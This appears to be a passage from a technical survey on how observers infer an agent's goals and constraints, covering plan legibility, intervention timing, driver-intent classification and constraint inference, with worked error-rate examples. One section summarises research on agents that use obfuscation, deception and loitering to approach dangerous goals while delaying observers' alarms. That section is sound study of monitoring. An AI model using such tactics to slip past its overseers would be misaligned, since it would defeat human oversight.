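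These figures are numbers of actions, but a true positive rate measured after a fixed number of actions would depend on the observer in the same way. The rate applies to one planner paired with one observer, and changing the observer can reverse the ranking of two planners.

The observer may also have a different model of the environment from the robot's. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes a rescue robot whose commander follows its position on a map that does not show obstacles. The robot has to work out which route would make its goal clearest on the commander's map, but it has to drive that route through the real building. In the paper's illustration, the legible route crosses obstacles that an easier route avoids.

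Making a plan more legible can make it much longer. When Persiani and Hellström searched for the most legible plans without penalising length, their block-stacking plans were on average 2.4 times as legible as the shortest ones, but 6.2 times as long. In intrusion detection, they found no improvement in legibility when the observer saw every action in full.

### Simulated and human observers

A planner tuned to a simulated observer will be readable to people only if they reason like that observer. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that almost all the work they surveyed assumed a perfectly rational observer.

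*Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (2022) compared several models with data from 30 people who watched a robot arm reach for one of two targets. The arm followed 14 paths, from straight to strongly curved, and viewers pressed a key as soon as they thought they knew the target. Dragan's legibility method explained only 5% of the variation in average response times between paths, which is no better than chance. Three standard cost-based recognisers explained 39%. A model that also had a library of the 14 paths explained 69%.

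People were slowest on paths that partly overlapped with a path to the other target, even though they saw only one path at a time. The study attributes this to people remembering paths from earlier trials and comparing new movements with them. If so, a robot's legibility may change as people get used to it. The evidence is limited to one simple task, and the best model had the advantage of knowing every path in advance.

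In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) asked 100 people to judge which of two goals a player was pursuing in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Before seeing any move, people favoured goals that looked easier. On one set of maps, they gave the easy goal an average probability of 0.69. After a move that could serve either goal, this rose to 0.86 if the player had moved quickly, but only to 0.75 if the player had paused first. A robot's pauses may therefore affect what people infer about its goal, even if its planner accounts only for its actions.

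Zhang and colleagues also found that Ramírez and Geffner's method matched people's answers much less closely than a model of a player who plans while moving did. People seemed to assume that the player had not planned the whole solution in advance. This is a problem for transparent planning, because the planner that did so well with cost-based observers was tuned to an approximation of Ramírez and Geffner's method.

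### Hiding a goal and arousing suspicion

A planner that can predict an observer's beliefs can also use those predictions to hide its goal. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) notes that the same models of human observers can support explanation, obfuscation or deception. Chakraborti and colleagues describe goal obfuscation as the inverse of legibility. A legible plan minimises the number of candidate goals that fit the observations, and an obfuscating plan maximises it.

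Keeping several goals plausible may not hide the real one if the observer has a copy of the planner. The observer could run it for each candidate goal and see which run matches the observed behaviour. Chakraborti and colleagues call a plan secure if the planner would produce the same observations for each of the goals being kept plausible, so that this comparison does not reveal the real one.

Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, programmed agents to approach dangerous goals in three indirect ways:

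- Obfuscation keeps a dangerous goal and a safe one about equally probable.
- Deception keeps some other goal at least as probable as the true one. The agent goes halfway to the dangerous goal, takes a detour to a random place, and repeats this until it is close.
- Loitering means moving about at random near the dangerous goal before completing the task.

"Near" here means roughly the distance within which the dangerous goal is certain to be the most probable candidate. If the dangerous goal is 20 steps from the start, the only safe goal is 18 steps from the start, and they are 10 steps apart, this distance is (10 + 20 − 18) / 2, or 6 steps.

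Thirty people watched videos of these agents and of others that went directly to a safe or a dangerous goal. The settings were a warehouse with possible thieves, a hospital where robots might sabotage MRI scanners, and a delivery network that could bring together the ingredients of an explosive. Viewers could flag an agent as suspicious and then stop it.

| Behaviour | Flagged | Stopped | Steps before flag | Steps from nearest dangerous goal when flagged |
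|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, safe goal | 23% | 13% | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| Direct, dangerous goal | 92% | 81% | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Obfuscation | 85% | 74% | 23.9 | 11.3 |
| Deception | 88% | 79% | 30.2 | 11.6 |
| Loitering | 87% | 82% | 22.3 | 14.6 |

With "dangerous" as the positive class, viewers had an FPR of 0.23 and a TPR of 0.85 to 0.92, depending on the behaviour. Four in five videos showed a dangerous agent, so viewers may have been more inclined to judge an agent dangerous than they would be in an ordinary hospital.

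Viewers flagged the openly dangerous agents at least as often as the devious ones, so the abstract's description of the generated behaviours as "significantly more suspicious than the baselines" is true of the safe baseline but not of the openly dangerous agents. Obfuscation and deception mainly delayed the alarm and let the agent get closer. Viewers watched loitering agents for an average of 8.2 actions between flagging and stopping them, compared with 2.5 for openly dangerous agents.

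### A readable goal is not a safe one

Suppose a hospital robot is going to raid the drug store and moves to that side of the corridor as soon as it leaves the loading bay. Every guard correctly names its destination, so its planner has a TPR of 1. Another robot is delivering bandages to the supply room, but its route doesn't show where it is going until the last few metres. Guards who must name its destination before then can only guess, and they are right half the time. A ranking by legibility would put the first robot's planner above the second's, even though the first robot is raiding the drug store.

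In the experiment by Masters and colleagues, viewers easily recognised the openly dangerous agents, but being easy to recognise did not make those agents safe. Viewers also flagged nearly a quarter of the safe agents as dangerous, even though these agents took efficient routes. They were much more likely to flag safe agents in the delivery network, where early testers had found the actions hard to interpret.

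Making a goal readable can add risks. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the legible path passes closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because this helps the observer tell the two goals apart. A robot may also communicate the wrong thing. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people repeatedly walked past a robot in a narrow hallway. One version of the robot made its destination clear, and others signalled which side they would pass on. People rated the destination-signalling robot as less competent and more likely to bump into them than a robot that adapted its passing side to theirs. Some complained that it took the same path as they did. Knowing its destination was of little use to them, since the robot could only go one way.

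Defenders of legibility can reply that a readable planner is easier to supervise, even if its goal is harmful. The results on suspicious behaviour support this. Viewers flagged openly dangerous agents about 15 steps from the nearest dangerous goal, but flagged obfuscating and deceptive agents only at about 11 steps, which would leave a guard less time to lock a door. Legibility can also help people correct a robot that is mistaken. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier findings that legible motion leads people to give more informative feedback.

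This benefit depends on the observer knowing which goals are harmful and being able to stop the agent in time. It also depends on the planner continuing to signal its real goal. If the drug-store robot began turning towards the supply room first, it would easily mislead a guard who had learned to trust its early turns.

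## Deciding when to step in before harm occurs

An observer can identify an agent's goal correctly and still be too late to prevent harm. Suppose the hospital robot makes 100 trips to the drug store and enters it at step 8 each time. Observers A and B each raise the alarm on 80 of these trips, A always at step 5 and B always at step 9. With "bound for the drug store" as the positive class, both have a TPR of 0.80.

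If a guard needs two steps to lock the door, an alarm is useful only if it comes by step 6. Counting later alarms as misses leaves A's TPR at 0.80 and cuts B's to 0. If the guard needed four steps, A's TPR would also be 0. A TPR that takes timing into account therefore depends on both the observer and how quickly someone can respond.

### The Intervention Problem

Weerawardhana, Whitley and Roberts (2022) defined this kind of decision as the Intervention Problem in *Models of Intervention*. At each step, a user proposes an action, and an observer either allows it or interrupts. The observer knows the user's goal and also knows of an undesirable state that the user is unaware of. Because the observer sees each action before it takes effect, even an alarm at the last action can prevent the harm.

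Identifying the user's goal does not solve this problem, because the user is not trying to reach the undesirable state. In one example, a user crosses a grid that contains a hidden pit. Three routes to the destination are equally short, and two of them pass through the pit. On those two routes, every move towards the pit is also an efficient move towards the destination, so Ramírez and Geffner's cost-based method cannot distinguish between the two "goals" until the user has fallen in.

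Weerawardhana and colleagues labelled each action as needing intervention (the positive class) or not. In four of their five benchmarks, the positives are actions that directly cause the undesirable state. In the fifth, Blocks-2, the danger builds up over several actions. A user stacks lettered blocks to spell CUP, while a competitor moves a T block that the user cannot see. Once the competitor has put the T on the P, the user's next moves will spell CUT, so intervention is needed from that point on.

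To make its decision, the observer maps out the possible continuations and calculates five features:

- risk, the average probability of the paths that lead to the undesirable state, assuming that the user picks among the available actions at random
- desirability, the same average for paths that reach the user's goal safely
- the average number of actions left before the undesirable state
- the average number of actions left before the goal on the safe paths
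- the share of the undesirable state's preconditions that are already true

A path that requires one choice among three actions and then two choices between two actions has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 0.08. Risk is the average probability of the paths to the pit, so adding a second path with the same probability would leave the risk at 0.08, even though the user would be twice as likely to fall in.

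Mapping every continuation can take too long in large problems. A second method generates up to 50 plans for each outcome and measures how closely the user's behaviour resembles them.

Weerawardhana and colleagues trained four standard classifiers on each set of features and compared them with three goal recognisers, which raised an alarm when the undesirable state was the most probable goal. They used the two block-stacking benchmarks, two grids with traps (EasyIPC and Navigator), and a task in which a ferry had to avoid a compromised port. The table gives the range of F1 scores over three test sets.

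| Observer | Blocks-1 | Blocks-2 | EasyIPC | Ferry | Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All continuations** | | | | | |
| Naive Bayes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Decision tree | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72–0.90 |
| Logistic regression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| **Sampled plans** | | | | | |
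| Naive Bayes | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02–0.34 | 1.00 |
| Decision tree | 0.25 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24–0.86 | 0.62–1.00 |
| Logistic regression | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.46–0.67 | 0.23–1.00 | 0.60–0.98 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.13–0.81 | 0.61–1.00 |
| **Goal recognisers** | 0.36–0.43 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.10–0.23 | 0.10–0.47 | No alarms |

An F1 of 1.00 means the observer had no false alarms and no misses. In Navigator, the goal recognisers never raised an alarm, so their FPR was 0 and their FNR was 1.

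The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because, in Blocks-1 and EasyIPC, three of the four classifiers relied on a single feature, the number of actions left before the undesirable state. When the label marks the action that causes that state, this number nearly reveals the label. The scores therefore show that a program with a complete model of the task can detect when the undesirable state is one action away. The goal recognisers did almost as well as the classifiers in Blocks-2, the only benchmark where danger develops gradually. Weerawardhana and colleagues deliberately made the other four benchmarks hard for goal recognition.

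Mapping all the continuations also takes time. The average decision took under 0.07 seconds in the block-stacking problems, but up to 5.7 seconds in EasyIPC. The longer delay might be acceptable for a program that can hold an action until the check finishes, but not for one that monitors a moving car.

### Warning people who are solving a puzzle

Weerawardhana and colleagues also tested their approach on 136 people playing Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide cars and trucks around a small grid to let one car out. They told participants that one vehicle was forbidden and that they could solve the puzzle without moving it, but not which vehicle. Sixty-six of the participants moved the forbidden vehicle.

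The observer used features of the moves so far, such as how often a player had undone a move or freed space around the forbidden vehicle. It did not try to predict players' plans, since people often explore and backtrack. Separate classifiers predicted whether the player would move the forbidden vehicle one, two or three moves later. The table gives TPR, then precision.

| Classifier | One move ahead | Two moves | Three moves |
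|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.95 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 0.91 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.95 |
| Decision tree | 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.89 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.90 / 0.73 | 0.86 / 0.74 | 0.90 / 0.68 |

Ramírez and Geffner's method had a true positive rate of 0.56 and a precision of 0.67 one move ahead when it treated both outcomes as equally likely beforehand.

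The paper does not give false positive rates (FPRs), but they can be estimated. The test group was 30% of the participants, or about 41 people, and the published rates fit a group in which 21 moved the forbidden vehicle and 20 did not. With that split, logistic regression would have had two or three false alarms, an FPR of 0.10 to 0.15. The decision tree, one move ahead, would have had eight false alarms, an FPR of 0.40.

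Predictions three moves ahead were surprisingly about as good as predictions one move ahead, possibly because the classifiers were partly identifying the puzzle. Each person solved one of ten puzzles, and the same puzzles appeared in training and testing. In three of them nobody moved the forbidden vehicle, and in two others everybody did. Always guessing the more common outcome for each puzzle, regardless of the player's moves, would give a TPR of 0.89, an FPR of 0.16 and a precision of 0.84 across all 136 people. This method has the unfair advantage of using everyone's results, but in a group of 41 people, logistic regression would beat it by only about one more true positive and one fewer false positive.

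The test also used hindsight. For people who moved the forbidden vehicle, the researchers cut the record one, two or three moves before they did so and asked for a single prediction. A real observer would have to decide at every move and so would have many more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Drivers approaching an intersection

An observer of traffic usually cannot block an action, so it has to recognise danger early enough for someone to react. Aoude and How (2009), in *Using Support Vector Machines and Bayesian Filtering for Classifying Agent Intentions*, simulated a car waiting at a four-way stop while another approached from the right. The observer had to label the approaching driver as dangerous (the positive class) or harmless.

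A support vector machine provisionally judges once a second whether an approaching car is dangerous, based on its distance, heading and speed. This kind of classifier separates two groups of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. Aoude and How trained it on 270 made-up combinations of distance, heading and speed, which they labelled using simple rules. For example, they labelled a nearby car dangerous if it was pointing almost directly at the waiting car, unless it was moving very slowly.

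A Bayesian filter then combines these judgements, so that one odd reading does not decide the matter. If the support vector machine has answered "harmless" *h* times and "dangerous" *d* times, the filter estimates the probability that its next answer will be "harmless" as

(*h* + 1) / (*h* + *d* + 2).

The final label is "dangerous" if the estimated probability that the driver is harmless is below 0.8. The estimate starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.8 after three "harmless" answers in a row. A single "dangerous" answer raises the number of "harmless" answers needed from three to seven, so a driver who speeds for one second needs seven seconds of good driving to be labelled "harmless". To make the filter respond faster, Aoude and How tried a second version that gives older answers less weight.

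They tested both versions on 30 dangerous and 30 harmless cars.

| Version | Misses | False alarms | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers count equally | 0 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Older answers count less | 2 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

There were only 30 dangerous cars, so even with a perfect TPR, the true miss rate could be as high as about 11%. The second version's results may also slightly overstate its performance, because Aoude and How chose its weights by trying several options on the same simulations.

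Although the title refers to intentions, the ground truth was what the car did. A car counted as dangerous if it hit the waiting car or failed to stop. A driver who lost control on a slippery road could therefore have counted as dangerous, while one who sped towards the intersection and braked sharply at the last moment counted as harmless. An alarm about the second driver was a false positive, though many people would have wanted the warning.

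Aoude and How focused on the label when the cars were less than 20 metres apart. They did not report how much time this left, but a car at 70 kilometres per hour covers 20 metres in about one second.

*Behavior Classification Algorithms at Intersections and Validation using Naturalistic Data* (Aoude, Desaraju and colleagues, 2011), a follow-up with real traffic, used radar and camera records from a junction with traffic lights in Christiansburg, Virginia. The positive class was drivers who ran a red light. The observer had to decide by the time the car was 1.6 seconds or 10 metres from the intersection, whichever came first.

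They compared the earlier method with one based on hidden Markov models, which treat driving as a sequence of unobserved modes, each with its own typical speeds and accelerations. One model learned from drivers who stopped and another from drivers who did not, and the label depended on which model fitted the new driver better. The initial tests used 400 approaches and gave these results at different settings:

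| Method | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine and filter | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Hidden Markov models | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The support vector machine did better when false alarms had to be rare, and the hidden Markov models caught more violators when a false positive rate above 0.10 was acceptable.

A later patent, Aoude, Desaraju and colleagues (2015), *System and Method for Providing Driver Behavior Classification at Intersections*, explains the choice of deadline. It cites data showing that 45% of drivers can react to a warning within 1.0 second, 80% within 1.6 seconds and 90% within 2.0 seconds. The inventors expected earlier decisions to be less accurate because they use fewer measurements. They also capped the FPR at 5%, following car industry recommendations, so that drivers would tolerate the system.

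These figures can be used to estimate how often a driver at risk would get a usable warning, assuming that the driver's ability to react in time is independent of whether the observer spots the violator. With a TPR of 0.74 at 1.6 seconds, the driver would get a usable warning for 0.74 × 0.80, or about 60%, of violators. At 2.0 seconds, a TPR of 0.66 would give the same result. At 1.0 second, even a perfect observer would help in only 45% of cases.

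### Counting steps or whole episodes

Weerawardhana and colleagues scored their benchmarks action by action, whereas Aoude and How scored each car once. The two ways of counting can give very different rates for the same behaviour.

Suppose the hospital robot makes ten trips of 20 steps each, and two of the trips are to the drug store. On those two trips, the last five steps before the door are labelled "step in now". The observer raises an alarm for one of those five steps on each drug store trip. It also raises a one-step alarm on four of the eight harmless trips.

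| Unit | Real positives | Caught | Real negatives | False alarms | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 10 | 2 | 190 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Trip | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The observer seems to miss most of the danger and disturb almost nobody if we calculate its rates per step, but over whole trips it catches every raid and interrupts half of all legitimate deliveries. If a guard acts on a single alarm, the per-trip rates are the ones that matter.

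The gap between the per-step and per-episode FPRs grows with the length of the episode. If each safe step independently triggers a false alarm with probability *p*, a harmless episode of *n* steps has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* of containing at least one false alarm. With *p* at 0.01 and 100 steps, that probability is 0.63. In practice, false alarms often come in clusters, which lowers it.

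The intersection simulation shows the same effect. The filter starts at 0.5, below the threshold of 0.8, so in the version that counts all answers equally, every car is labelled "dangerous" for at least its first two readings. Scoring each car once, when it is close, leaves out all these early false alarms. It would also be wrong to say that the observer recognised the dangerous cars early, since it labelled them "dangerous" before it had any evidence.

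### Measures that include time

Min, Baikadi and colleagues (2016), in *A Generalized Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Player Goal Recognition*, dealt with a similar problem in GOALIE, a set of measures for programs that infer what a video game player is trying to do. Besides the share of correct predictions per action, it has four measures that treat a player's actions towards one goal as a sequence:

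- The convergence rate is the share of sequences in which the last prediction is correct.
- The *n*-early convergence rate also requires the *n* predictions before the last one to be correct.
- The convergence point shows how far through a sequence the observer settles on the right goal for good. It averages only over sequences whose last prediction is correct, and lower is better.
- The standardised convergence point includes the other sequences too, and gives each of them a score slightly above 1.

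Min and colleagues added the standardised version because the ordinary one can give a worse observer a better score. For example, two observers each watch two sequences of three actions, and lower scores are better. The first observer is right throughout one sequence and wrong throughout the other. Its convergence point is 1/3, because only the sequence it got right counts. The second observer does equally well on the first sequence and is right from the second action onwards in the other. Its convergence point is (1/3 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.50, which is worse than the first observer's. The standardised scores are 0.83 for the first observer and 0.50 for the second.

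The same thing happened with data from 137 pupils playing *Crystal Island: Outbreak*, an educational game with seven goals. The three observers were a Markov logic network, which combines hand-written rules with probabilities, and two neural networks. One of the neural networks, an LSTM (long short-term memory network), processes actions in order.

| Measure | Markov logic network | Feedforward network | LSTM |
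|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions per action | 55% | 62% | 66% |
| Convergence rate | 49% | 70% | 71% |
| 1-early convergence rate | 47% | 65% | 69% |
| Convergence point | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Standardised convergence point | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The Markov logic network had the best convergence point only because that measure excluded the 51% of sequences in which the network's final prediction was wrong.

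Even the standardised version penalises a complete failure only slightly. A sequence of *n* actions that never converges scores (*n* + 1) / *n*, which is 1.33 for three actions but only 1.01 for 100. Suppose half of a robot's trips are dangerous and every trip has 100 steps. An observer that always answers "dangerous" scores 0.01 on the dangerous trips and 1.01 on the others, for an average of 0.51. An observer that gets every trip right from the halfway point scores almost the same, 0.50. Min and colleagues leave open how large the penalty should be.

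GOALIE also has no deadline. It measures progress as a share of the sequence, so a convergence point of 0.5 could leave the guard two steps or fifty. Its convergence measures also depend on the final prediction, even though an observer that raises the alarm at step 5 and withdraws it at step 9 may already have given the guard time to lock the door. Finally, they treat all mistakes alike, so confusing two harmless errands counts the same as overlooking a raid.

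Scores for an observer that has to prevent harm are more informative if the scorer first fixes the response time, counts any alarm that leaves less time than that as a miss, and reports the share of harmless episodes with at least one false alarm. Repeating the calculation for several response times would show that observer A in the opening example is useful only to a guard who needs three steps or fewer to respond.

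## Inferring which limits an agent respects

In the intervention experiments, the observer knew in advance which outcome to prevent. But an agent's limits are often unwritten, so an observer has to infer them from detours, such as the hospital robot's long loop around the corridor outside the drug store. If "off limits" is the positive class, a false negative is a real constraint that the observer misses, and a false positive is a constraint it infers where none exists.

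### Adding one constraint at a time

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. It assumes that the observer already knows the agent's reward, a score for each route, which avoids the harder task of recovering a whole reward function. For the robot, let the reward be minus the length of the route. An agent that respects a set of constraints C then takes a permitted route with probability

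P(route | C) = e^(reward of the route) / Z(C),

and never takes a forbidden one. Z(C) is the sum of e^(reward) over all permitted routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The likelihood of several independent trips is the product of their probabilities.

The rewards of the observed trips are fixed, so the observer can raise the likelihood only by shrinking Z(C), which means forbidding routes that the agent never took. Forbidding the most probable unused routes shrinks it most. Suppose there are three ways to the supply room:

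| Route | Length | Expected share of trips, no constraints | Expected share, corridor forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 0.876 | 0 |
| Loop | 12 | 0.118 | 0.953 |
| Basement | 15 | 0.006 | 0.047 |

Maximising the likelihood without any restraint would forbid every place the robot had not visited. The algorithm therefore adds one constraint at a time. It picks the one that rules out the largest share of the expected routes without ruling out any observed trip, and stops when the fit improves too little. It measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the expected routes match the observed ones exactly and grows as they differ. A constraint that rules out a share *p* of the currently expected routes shrinks Z(C) by the factor 1 − *p*, so the divergence falls by

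−ln(1 − *p*).

Forbidding the corridor lowers the divergence by about 2.1, and then forbidding the basement lowers it by only another 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm forbids the corridor and stops. With a threshold of 0.01, it would forbid the basement as well, whether or not the basement was really off limits.

Scobee and Sastry left the number of trips out of this formula because they wanted a stopping rule that did not depend on how many demonstrations they had. As a result, the rule does not reflect how strong the evidence is. A constraint that rules out 10% of the expected routes just passes the 0.1 threshold after a single trip, although an unrestricted agent would avoid those routes 90% of the time. After 100 trips that all avoid those routes, the constraint passes by the same narrow margin, although an unrestricted agent would have only about a 0.00003 chance of avoiding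 them every time.

More trips help in a different way, by ruling out candidate limits. The algorithm treats a place as permitted if any trip passes through it, even by mistake, so if the robot had strayed into the corridor just once, the algorithm could never have forbidden it.

### The 9-by-9 grid

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a grid of 81 cells. A simulated agent that preferred short routes travelled from the bottom left corner to the bottom right and could move in eight directions. Constraints could forbid a cell, a direction of movement or a coloured feature attached to certain cells. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm selected constraints of all three types, and its selections matched real ones.

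The method never identified the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, and more demonstrations would not have changed this. The goal was on the right, so even an unrestricted agent would hardly ever have made that move, and forbidding it would have ruled out too few expected routes to pass the threshold.

They also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten sets of demonstrations each time. Lower thresholds led to more false constraints, and more demonstrations led to fewer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, many of the selected constraints were false even though the expected routes closely matched the observed ones, so a close fit is poor evidence that the constraints are right.

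In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor that the researchers had divided into one-foot squares. The algorithm detected the obstacle but missed some of its squares and inferred three constraints that did not exist. Scobee and Sastry point out that the squares it found made visits to any part of the obstacle unlikely. That protection might not hold for someone approaching from another side.

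### A false positive rate that is a false discovery rate

Scobee and Sastry define their "false positive rate" as the share of selected constraints that are not real. This is the false discovery rate, and it can be much higher than the usual false positive rate, which is the share of permitted cells that are wrongly selected. Suppose 5 of the 81 cells are off limits, and an algorithm selects 4 of them along with 4 permitted cells. The false discovery rate is 4/8, or 50%, while the false positive rate is 4/76, or about 5%.

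| | Selected | Not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off limits | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Permitted | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 8 | 73 | 81 |

The false discovery rate is 4 / 8, or 50%, while the false positive rate is 4 / 76, or about 5%. A reader who compared the 50% with another paper's 5% might conclude that one algorithm was ten times worse, even if both had made the same mistakes.

The false positive rate falls as the map grows, just as it does with longer lists of candidate goals. With the same selections on a grid of 400 cells, the rate would be 4 / 395, or 1%, but half of the selected constraints would still be wrong.

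Neither rate counts misses. An algorithm that selected one real constraint and stopped would score 0 on both, despite missing four of the five.

### Constraints that carry a penalty

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to soft constraints, which an agent may break by accepting a penalty. The method learns a penalty for each cell, direction and colour, and converts it into a probability that a constraint exists. Because an agent may break these constraints, one trip through a cell no longer proves that the cell is permitted. The method also works when actions sometimes fail.

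In this work, a false positive is a nonexistent constraint whose learned probability exceeds the true one by more than a set margin. The rate is the number of false positives divided by "Num. Constraints", a term the work does not define. In the example with 81 cells, it could mean the 8 selected constraints, the 5 real ones or all 81 candidates, giving 50%, 80% or 5%. None of these is the number of permitted cells, which is the denominator a false positive rate requires. If the denominator is the number of real constraints, the result can exceed 100%.

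The main test used random grids with six forbidden cells and ten sets of 100 demonstrations. Errors fell sharply with more demonstrations. With a margin of 0.2, the method "almost never" added a nonexistent constraint, even with few demonstrations. However, Glazier and colleagues singled out that margin because it gave the lowest false positive score. On Scobee and Sastry's original grid, the method matched or beat theirs on false positives when it treated any probability of at least 0.6 as a constraint. A cut-off above 0.7 produced fewer false positives but a worse fit, because the method selected too few constraints.

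*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the same method, also reported false negatives and found that they too became rarer with more demonstrations. The 2022 paper left them out, arguing that they can be very misleading because demonstrations may contain no information about blocked cells that no reasonable path goes near.

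This is a fair reason not to count such misses against the algorithm, but the robot still hasn't learned those constraints and may break them on its next job. An evaluator could report two miss rates, one for constraints that affected the demonstrated routes and one for the rest.

A penalty and a ban can also explain the same behaviour but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives an example in which the best route earns 10 but crosses a forbidden cell, and the best detour earns 9. If an expert always takes the detour, a penalty of 1.5 on the cell explains this as well as a ban does. But if the detour earns only 8 in a new environment, a robot that had learned the penalty would cross the cell, since it would still earn 8.5. A robot that had learned the ban would take the detour.

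### The right behaviour from the wrong constraints

Researchers often judge a learned constraint by training a new agent to obey it and watching what that agent does. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) mainly measured how often the agent broke the true constraint and how much reward it collected before breaking it.

In an appendix, they also compared the learned constraints with the true ones. They ran four methods on 7-by-7 grids with four layouts of forbidden cells. Three of the methods mostly produced agents that behaved much like the expert. But the learned constraints differed significantly from the true ones, and in most cases the forbidden area was too large. Two of the methods included a term meant to keep this area small, but it had only a limited effect.

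An agent that sticks to the expert's route never enters the cells that the observer has wrongly marked as forbidden, so these errors don't affect its score. They would matter if the agent had to start somewhere else or if something blocked its usual route.

The number of violations can be misleading too. In a simulation of motorway driving, the method with the fewest speeding violations broke the limit in 14% of runs, compared with 24% for the benchmark's own method. But the first method's cars left the road much more often than the other methods' cars and earned far less reward.

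### Places the agent had no reason to visit

In their survey, Liu and colleagues show three different forbidden areas that each explain the same route, and conclude that behaviour cannot identify the true one. A common response is to choose the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. This gives a definite answer, but the real constraints may not be the smallest such set.

By Bayes' rule, each trip that avoids a place multiplies the odds that the place is off limits by 1 / *q*, where *q* is the probability that an unrestricted robot would have avoided it anyway. Suppose every place starts with a 5% probability of being off limits. The table adds a top-floor storeroom that is not on any route to the supply room.

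| Place | *q* | After 1 trip | After 20 trips | After 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.124 | 0.30 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Basement, given that the corridor is forbidden | 0.953 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Storeroom | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The storeroom's probability never changes, because the robot would stay away whether or not it was allowed in. No number of trips to the supply room can show whether the storeroom is off limits.

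Algorithms differ in how they classify such places as allowed or forbidden. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm treats them as allowed unless forbidding them improves the fit enough. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar stopping rule but learns the experts' preferences at the same time. In their test, one group of simulated experts liked grass, another liked rocks, and neither could cross water. The method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary tiles that no expert had visited.

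Watching the agent do different jobs can help. If the robot had to deliver something next to the storeroom and went the long way round, the observer would then have some evidence. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that its active method made fewer errors of both kinds than random sampling when recovering constraints on simulated motion. Other agents' reactions can also be informative. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) studied pairs of physically coupled robots. For two arms on fixed bases, using both robots' behaviour roughly halved the error compared with using only that of the robot whose constraints were unknown.

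Without such evidence, the observer can abstain by labelling the storeroom "unknown" on the map. A robot could then ask a person before going in, which it would have no reason to do if the storeroom were labelled "permitted".

### Missed and invented constraints

Missing a real constraint is usually more dangerous than inferring a false one. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) infers which steps of a task must come before others. A false ordering rule makes some steps wait unnecessarily, but a missed rule lets a step start too early, which crashes the task.

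If missing a constraint does ten times as much damage as inventing one, it is better to treat a place as off limits whenever the probability that it is off limits is above 1/11, or about 0.09. After 20 trips, that probability is 0.12 for the basement, so the robot should stay out. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm with a threshold of 0.1 would let it in, because that threshold applies to the improvement in fit and does not depend on the damage each error would do.

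But excessive caution can also be dangerous. When Liu, Luo and colleagues required gaps of 40 or 60 metres between cars in their motorway simulation, even an agent given the rule performed poorly, because it often drove off the road to keep its distance. A wrongly inferred constraint could have the same effect if it ruled out the only safe option.

A useful evaluation therefore reports both errors. Shah and colleagues did so over 50 runs:

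| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Real constraints missed (FNR) | 4.5% |
| Permitted cells wrongly forbidden (FPR) | 2.1% |
| Selected constraints that were false (false discovery rate) | 13.1% |

Results varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.16 for precision and 0.11 for TPR. In a separate test of thresholds from 0.01 to 2.0, the highest threshold gave the lowest FPR. Under Scobee and Sastry's formula, a threshold of 2.0 accepts only constraints that rule out at least 86% of the expected routes, so it would accept few false constraints but also few real ones. The reported results for that test do not include how many real constraints were missed.

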